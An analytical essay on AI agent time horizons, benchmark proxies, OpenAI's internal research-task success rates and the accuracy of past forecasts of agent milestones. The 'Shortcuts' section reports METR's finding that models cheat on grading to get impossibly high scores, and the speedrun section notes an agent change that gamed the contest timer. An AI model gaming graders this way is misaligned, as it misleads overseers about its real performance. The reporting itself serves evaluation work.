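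The gap in levels also matters for the argument from long tasks, because agents' horizons should have been similar in every field if planning and memory were what limited them everywhere. The developers of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can stop an agent before its planning matters. Inaccurate clicks can't fully explain agents' poor results on computer use, though, since agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page.

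In some fields, time horizon doesn't work as a measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which means very little because a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. METR left video out of its main results for this reason. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

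WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, provides a more recent comparison. Its developer could not afford to time people, so he asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five score levels on every task. By these estimates, time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time was 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), between METR's long-run figure and its figures for recent models.

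The horizon lengths are much less certain than the growth rate. The four models' time estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the developer's own estimates for three tasks were 3 to 8 times shorter. Adjusting all the times to match his changes the doubling time only to 5.7 months. It also brings the horizons close to METR's, though he thinks this is probably a coincidence. The growth rate is stable because an error of the same factor at every task length shifts the trend line without changing its slope, as with METR's own human times. So two studies can agree on the growth rate even if their horizon lengths are wrong. These two also share a bias, since both mostly use programming tasks that a computer can grade.

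The WeirdML results also suggest that human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for models. When two goals supposedly took people equally long, models did worse if the goal was a very high score on one task than if it was a modest score on another. The developer suggests that a high score may depend on one clever idea, while a modest one may just need a lot of routine code, which a model writes quickly. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) repeated the position from its 2025 study that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't predict a 12-hour horizon in other fields, and we need evidence from workplaces to know whether it predicts useful work even in software.

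### Shortcuts and training on the proxy

Chess failed as a proxy for general ability because a narrow method was enough to win. Pokémon has the same weakness if any kind of system may play. In the PokéAgent Challenge, the best battlers used search or reinforcement learning, and none relied on a language model's reasoning. Nobody has shown as clearly that a narrow system can learn the whole of *Red* by itself. Karten and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with finishing the game, but the paper they cite, *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes agents that completed only an initial portion and had not yet tackled cutting trees or solving puzzles. When a general model plays with little help, the remaining shortcuts are recalling game guides and trying every option.

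AI systems that take shortcuts on software tasks usually do so by fooling the grader. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that AI systems were cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. How METR counts such runs can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finishing *Red* is harder to fake because viewers can watch the ending, so the game is arguably the better proxy in this respect.

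Training can also make a task a poor proxy, and this is harder to notice because no one has to break a rule. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and grade. Reinforcement learning needs such tasks, so developers can easily train models to do better on them, even without seeing the test questions. Benchmarks are therefore likely to be easier for models than real work in the same field. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make AI progress in general look faster than it is.

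A proxy based on only a few tasks is especially vulnerable to training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading time horizons in 2025 were between 1 and 4 hours, and METR's suite had just 14 tasks in that range. A company that trained on similar tasks could have raised its horizon considerably with little improvement elsewhere. There are still few tasks at the level of the newest models.

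Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's can weaken the score as evidence of general ability. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and skill specific to the benchmark, that the two vary independently, and that across past models their variances were 9 and 1. General ability then accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so if a model scores 10 points above average, 9 of those points reflect general ability on average. Now suppose some developers train heavily on similar tasks while others don't, and the variance of the specific skill also rises to 9. The same 10-point lead now reflects only 5 points of general ability on average. A forecaster who relies on the correlation among older models would still attribute 9 points to general ability and overrate the new model.

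Whether success on one task indicates general ability depends on why scores on different tasks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Completing a long task would be good evidence of progress elsewhere in the deep world. In the contingent world, it would mainly show that somebody had paid for progress on that kind of task, and scores would keep rising together only as long as developers kept spending on all the abilities.

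Epoch AI treats the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though a model could still learn general lessons from specialised tasks. The two worlds are extremes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos successfully predicted newer models' scores, which suggests that the links between benchmarks have been fairly stable so far, but their method starts from five of the new model's own scores, whereas a milestone is a single result.

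Predictions tend to be less accurate for frontier models, the ones forecasters care about most. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a sample of the questions. Across 19 benchmarks, all of them relied on the new model resembling the old ones, and their accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than any used to fit the method. Inferring that an agent can do office work because it finished a game is a much bigger step than predicting its score on a single benchmark, so it deserves at least as much suspicion.

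To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained on, then checking whether the general factor predicts the scores. But outsiders rarely know what developers have trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a search for unusual tasks would turn up too many that seem unrelated to general ability. The fan-made Pokémon game that qingze gave to Claude Fable 5 comes close to being such a benchmark, at least until write-ups of that run are included in training data.

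## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October 2026, agents at the company completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By then, the strongest models could finish tasks on METR's tests that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). An agent's horizon can therefore be many times longer on a benchmark than at work. A forecaster can correct for such a gap if it stays constant, but if it grows, the correction soon goes out of date.

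### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

METR's original tasks are scored automatically and have clear goals. They involve no colleagues, rarely penalise mistakes and require no background knowledge of a project. Understanding AI points out that tasks at work are connected, involve other people and have goals that shift. If an engineer speeds up one program but breaks a colleague's, a benchmark that measures only the first program's speed would count the work as a success.

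The choice of tasks adds another bias. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so work that looks out of reach for longer rarely gets into a benchmark. METR's extreme example is making coffee in a real kitchen, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes.

Some of these differences should shorten an agent's horizon by a roughly constant factor. Automatic scoring could also affect how fast the horizon grows, because it makes tasks easy to train on. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and maths, where checking is easy, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

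### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

The tasks in OpenAI's figures are requests that its research staff made to coding agents during their work. OpenAI's earlier report with the same title, published in September, describes the method. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

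This is a record of real work, but it isn't a random sample, because researchers have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail. Messy tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, so leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate. Because the human times are estimates, some tasks may be in the wrong group.

The September figures include successes in which people intervened. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report gives success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

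Success rates varied greatly by type of work. In the table below, the rates for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
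| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the spread may reflect task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building infrastructure.

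OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Such changes could in principle account for all of it. If agents always completed 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, an increase in monitoring from 5% to 43% of requests would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any agent improving.

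A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI's September data show a smaller one in the same direction. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably in technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table. Researchers also began to delegate more high-level tasks, which probably lowered the overall success rate. The agents' true improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the figures suggest.

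### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from these data that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading. He also uses a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons that forecasters derive from capability indexes. These forecast horizons are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer, and 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times longer. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

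The benchmark side of his comparison is an extrapolation based on the rule that the horizon doubles with every five index points. Converting index scores to horizons seems to have overestimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured that model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Those ratios probably understate the gap, since Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI and Google were using by autumn.

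The human times may not be comparable either. Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, though he says the gap is larger than that. If OpenAI's estimates are for experienced staff, dividing the gap by ten leaves only a factor of three or four. But OpenAI describes its estimates as just the time a human would take. If that means a capable newcomer, the tenfold adjustment doesn't apply, and the gap must have other causes.

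METR's horizon formula gives a rough check on whether the gap is growing. The check assumes that every task took its group's middle length on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other, and draws each month's success curve through the two groups' success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
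| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's 4.3 months for models since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely changed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, the horizon should have grown 3.8-fold over these seven months. So the gap widened, as Naam says, but much less at 50% success than at 80%.

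The 80% horizons are also much less certain. They are far shorter than two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in this calculation, so they depend on the slope of the curve. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and its growth would look fairly strong.

Impossible requests also distort the estimate more at 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools, and he says his conclusions barely depend on this. In the rough calculation, however, assuming that one request in ten was impossible raises the October figure from 16 minutes to 26. If one in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and the horizon would depend more on the requests than on the agent. These corrections still leave a large gap, but they make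 Naam's claim about its growth much weaker than his claim about its size.

At 50% success, one can measure the gap in time without an index. The October horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes falls between METR's results for o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). OpenAI's agents were doing about as well on real work as the best public models had done on METR's tests 14 to 18 months earlier.

Agents can also be useful well before they reach an 80% success rate. If an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, and writing the request and checking the result take a researcher 20 minutes, delegating the task saves about an hour on average. This may help explain why 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers told the company that they would rather have its latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, as Infobae reports. The saving depends on quick checking, though, and TechRadar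 notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. If requesting and checking the work together take an hour, the average saving falls to 23 minutes.

### Work that calls for judgement

OpenAI could only count tasks with an identifiable outcome. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR also tested work whose results are a matter of judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

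Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass METR's bar even if its researchers would not use it. However, Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so it is safest to treat the best result as a near miss or a marginal pass.

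The ratings suggest improvement, but researchers can't calculate a doubling time from labels like "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness to the company, saying that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. According to Infobae, the staff who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

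### What it costs an agent to match a person

Some research problems have a clear score but no endpoint. For these, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the money, and above it the person does. The measure is based on the assumption that agents find the easy gains quickly and then run out of ideas sooner than people.

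METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. The contest resembles real AI research more closely than most benchmarks do, and developers have widely adopted one training method its contributors invented.

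To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors how long six of their records had taken. The records took about 140 hours in total and produced a 9.8% improvement, or 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's time estimates for all the records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

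METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record from March 2026. It re-ran the promising solutions at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

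The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress, as METR shows for the two best models:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, the two models even swap places. The speed-ups are steadier evidence because they don't depend on that price.

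The contest's maintainer also reviewed the changes behind these speed-ups. He would merge about 70% of the ideas, but those account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected one change that stopped training as soon as the model reached the accuracy target, which suited the contest's timer but would be fragile anywhere else. He called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs", though he praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data. His review is direct evidence that automatic scoring can count gains from changes a maintainer would reject.

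Even so, the agents did better here than Naam's figures suggest. At 16 hours for each 1%, the gains equal about 24 and 16 hours of human work, and the parts worth merging equal about 14 and 8 hours. The agents had a clear goal, a reliable score and a lot of computing power, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Their results suggest that an agent can do a day or more of useful human work on a real problem if it can measure its own progress, but few requests in an ordinary office come with a way to do that.

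The experiment probably understates what current agents can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's scaffold was also inefficient, and the starting record already included some improvements by agents, so some of the easy gains had already been made. However, the best gains were very small compared with the contributors' total effort, which METR values at about $250,000. METR also tested only agents working alone. Researchers who use agents as assistants might do better than agents or people alone, though METR cites an earlier study in which people did worse with AI than without it.

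### How much to discount a benchmark trend

For well-defined software and research tasks inside an AI company, a forecaster can shift METR's 50% trend about a year and a half later. For 80% success, Naam's ratios equal slightly more than five doublings, or a delay of about 18 to 23 months if horizons double every 3.6 to 4.3 months. These delays come from two companies in one year, and both are unusually good at using their own models, so other employers may be further behind.

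The required success rate matters even more for forecasts that run several years ahead. If both the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every five months from the October figures, OpenAI's agents would complete half of eight-hour tasks by about July 2027 and 80% of them in late 2028. If the 80% horizon instead kept growing at the slow rate in the rough calculation, they wouldn't reach 80% until 2034. OpenAI's data don't yet show which rate is right, so a forecast about agents working without supervision should cover both.

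The discount should be smaller for problems like the speedrun, where the agent can score its own attempts, although about half the measured gain may still be worthless to the people who have to use it. For work that depends on judgement, the evidence doesn't support any particular discount. A forecaster who expects such work to follow the software trend is assuming something that METR's tests have not confirmed.

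Predictions that AI research itself will speed up deserve even less confidence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process or make progress faster. He expects agents to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people with the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. He cites software companies where AI writes nearly all the code as a precedent. They ship features moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear.

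Arithmetic supports part of his argument. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI's agents are well short of that, because 46% is their success rate on one group of delegated tasks. The company's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. Meanwhile, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

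## How past forecasts of agent milestones turned out

Forecasters expected Claude to finish *Pokémon Red* about ten months before it did. In mathematics, AI reached several goals years or decades earlier than forecast. Forecasts of time horizons seem to have been more accurate, although METR's tests ran out of hard tasks before most of the forecast dates arrived.

### When Claude would finish *Pokémon Red*

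Metaculus opened a question on when Claude would finish Pokémon on 11 March 2025, shortly after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges. In a stored snapshot, five forecasters had a median of 13 July 2025, with half of their probability between 12 June and 4 September. They gave a 95.1% chance that Claude would finish by the end of 2025, but it finished in May 2026. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. By the time the question had eight forecasters, their estimate had moved past the end of 2025.

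One participant later wrote that the community had clearly overestimated Claude's speed, partly because the participant had kept sharing news and impressions of Claude's progress with the others. Taking the median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but not of an impression that several forecasters got from the same source. The narrow range of dates is therefore weak evidence of how much the five forecasters knew.

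They were also forecasting one lightly assisted agent. Gemini finished *Blue* in May 2025 and o3 finished *Red* in June, both with far more help, so a forecast of 13 July for language models with any scaffold would have been slightly late. Traders in a tiny Manifold market made a related mistake. Five of them at one point gave a 44% chance that another model would beat *Red* before Claude, which is what happened.

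Forecasts for the 2026 version of the Metaculus question were much more accurate. According to the same participant, the community had mostly expected a finish in May or June since February, and Opus 4.7 finished in May. By February, forecasters had nearly a year of evidence, including four Claude models in a row that failed to get past the fourth gym, which was a good reason not to assume that the next release would win. Their question was also easier because Opus 4.5 had already reached the last cave. They had to predict when one more improvement would come, about three months ahead, whereas the 2025 forecasters had to predict the timing of a series of improvements.

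### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In late 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR researcher asked colleagues what the record would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These answers imply a median of roughly 20 hours. That was close to the faster trend since 2023, but above the trend of doubling every seven months, which would have led to about 10 hours.

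Traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* market held almost the same view. Before METR added Opus 4.6 in February, they gave a 71% chance of a record above 16 hours, 34% above 24 hours and 23% above 32 hours.

Ajeya Cotra published her forecast on 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours, though she expected that to be too long for METR to measure accurately. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she started from Opus 4.5's five hours and applied the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours. She then raised the figure because growth might have sped up.

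By 5 March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought 24 hours was much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with ten months of the year left. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

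The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the 80% horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments). The longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table shows each median forecast and how fast horizons would have to double to reach it.

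| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected by the end of 2026 | Doubling time needed | Measured in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | METR staff | about 20 hours at 50% | 4.6 months | at least 16 hours |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours at 50% | 5.6 months | at least 16 hours |
| March 2026 | Cotra | over 100 hours at 50% | under 3.5 months | at least 16 hours |
| April to May 2026 | Experts | 3.4 hours at 80% | 7.1 months | 3 h 6 min |
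| April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | 3.5 hours at 80% | 6.9 months | 3 h 6 min |
| April to May 2026 | Public | 3 hours at 80% | 8.4 months | 3 h 6 min |

All the results in the last column come from Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' and superforecasters' medians fit METR's old seven-month doubling time almost exactly, so most of their error came from the trend they chose. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he forecast 6 hours as a member of the same panel. Doubling every 4.3 months from the survey's baseline gives 5.8 hours.

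The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median date for 80% success on 8-hour tasks was 2030. An agent that reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would need only 1.2 more doublings to get there, so the answers are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens from seven months to about two and a half years. The experts may have expected that, but it seems more likely that many of them answered the two questions separately.

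The 50% forecasts are harder to score because they all exceed 16 hours, the top of the suite's reliable range, and METR never promised to test every leading model. METR's staff expected this problem and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable number to report at the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used longer and different tasks, so their results don't exactly continue the old series. Faisal summarized those results as about a working week, and Todd used an index to estimate 30 to 40 hours. Both figures are near the top of Cotra's January range but below her March guess of over 100 hours, so she may have overcorrected.

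The choice of curve makes these horizon estimates more uncertain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 12-hour estimate that changed Cotra's mind could therefore have been less than 8 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could have been over 6 hours, in which case Todd's year-end forecast had already come true in May.

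### Cotra's ten milestones

In January Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of achieving by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), where she calls a prediction "falsified" if AI has achieved the task, even if she had given it an 80% chance, so that word does not appear in the table.

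| Field | Task at about 80% | State on 13 August | Task at about 20% | State on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Children's birthday party | Unclear | Wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Coherent 4-minute story | Close | Festival-style film of over 10 minutes | Not achieved, possible by December |
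| Game design | Two-hour visual novel of low quality | Probably achieved | Ten-hour text adventure or excellent visual novel | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Publishable paper, from scratch | Ambiguous |

The Pokémon milestone required an agent to "play Pokemon or a similarly difficult video game" and to do so "at least as well as a typical ten year old". Cotra ruled out any "special fine-tuning" and required a general-purpose scaffold that gives the agent no more help than Hershey's gives Claude. This wording excludes the kind of help that Gemini had in 2025, but it doesn't specify how to compare an agent with a child.

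The case for calling the milestone achieved depends mainly on Claude Fable 5, which finished *FireRed* in about 50 hours, because Opus 4.7 needed 325. Cotra thinks computation is the fairest basis for comparison, because she cares most about how efficiently an agent learns during the game. She estimates that a child's brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model uses 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At those rates, a child who plays for 30 hours uses as much computation as a model that processes 270 million tokens. But the brain figure is a rough guess, and the milestone didn't mention computation. Unlike the models, a child also starts without having read walkthroughs of the game. Calling the milestone achieved is reasonable, but another judge could have waited for a run that outsiders could inspect.

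The criterion for *Slay the Spire 2* changed from matching a top player in the January post to matching a top player who had spent 50 hours on the game in the August post, which is presumably easier. The result was the same under both criteria. Agents in a scaffold built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the scoring. Fable rated it likely that an agent had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol rated this unlikely, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable also initially scored the four-minute video as achieved, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

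Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones reached doesn't show this on its own. If a task has an 80% chance of being completed between mid-January and the end of December, and the daily chance stays constant until it is completed, it has a 62% chance of being completed by 13 August. About three of the five easier tasks should then have been completed by that date, and three were. For the harder tasks, the expected number was 0.6 and the actual number was zero or one. Cotra could reply that models improve during the year, so tasks are more likely to be completed in the later months and three by August is early. But the Olympiad takes place only in July, so that milestone could not have been reached early or late.

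### The *AI 2027* scenario and SWE-bench

*AI 2027* described a specific scenario with numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared actual progress on each measure with the predicted rate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the prediction, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. By February 2026, horizons had reportedly grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory of its model, so the model's forecast was close up to then. But the graph that readers saw in 2025 contained an error that made the curve steeper. Anyone who relied on it would have expected much faster growth, since the actual pace was only 0.66 times what it showed. Growth stayed fast after February 2026. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes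 to Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, the 80% horizon doubled about every 3.7 months, although METR changed its task suite between the two measurements.

Naam grades the same scenario much more harshly because he compares it with agents' success on research tasks inside OpenAI. Both grades can be right, since the curve was a forecast of results on METR's benchmark, and Naam questions how well that benchmark represents actual work.

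Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and Pimpale and colleagues' two-step method predicted 87% for the best agents by the start of 2026. The actual figure at the end of 2025 was 81%. Cotra, who took part in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark in it. A likely reason for the SWE-bench misses is that the tasks agents still fail on an old benchmark include faulty ones, which a more capable model won't necessarily pass.

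Across all measures, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything after the scenario's publication in April 2025 is delayed in proportion, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at the 65% pace, or from August 2027 to December 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they don't rely on this calculation alone.

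AI may now be speeding up software research more than *AI 2027* predicted for this point. In February the *AI 2027* team judged that the speed-up was smaller than they had predicted. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which thezvi puts several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's interval starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the public evidence can't establish by how much.

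### Mathematics

Nearly all the forecasts in mathematics underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, though they did not solve the hardest problem. A year later, several had perfect scores.

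Todd had expected the best models to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems with known answers. They scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a log-odds scale, which adjusts for scores flattening near the top, they improved three to four times as fast as he had expected, even though his forecast was more optimistic than most.

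Forecasts were furthest off on unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says he expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

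He also identifies two errors in how he used trends. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow rates, but the fast rate continued. The second error was misjudging gains at low scores. On the scale where progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks like going from 10% to 12%.

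### Errors in the trend and errors in the task

Trend forecasts were not clearly better than forecasts of single tasks. Forecasts of time horizons were off by months, but Todd's extrapolation for FrontierMath was more than three years too slow. Among single tasks, Claude's win came ten months later than forecast in 2025 and about on time in 2026, while the Olympiad gold and the Millennium problem came earlier than forecast. How far ahead people forecast probably matters as much as what they forecast. The worst misses were in mathematics, but those forecasts were also made furthest ahead, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the length of the forecast explains the errors.

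The time-horizon forecasts missed mainly because of the trend they assumed. Experts who used a seven-month doubling time predicted horizons that were too short, while anyone who used about four months came close. Claude won later than forecast mainly because of the task itself, since one weak skill held back every model and the question covered only one scaffold. Cotra's forecasts about a birthday party and a mathematics paper are unresolved because of their wording, or because nobody has made a proper attempt.

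A single forecast can combine these errors. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. Part of the change came from shortening his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed his view of what the task requires, lowering the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

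Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI fits mathematics well. It also fits most of the horizon forecasts, though Cotra's March guess looks like an exception. It doesn't fit SWE-bench in 2025. Game milestones came late at first, but later ones came roughly on time. There is no sign of logistics milestones coming early, and Cotra is confident she would have heard about the first wedding planned entirely by AI.

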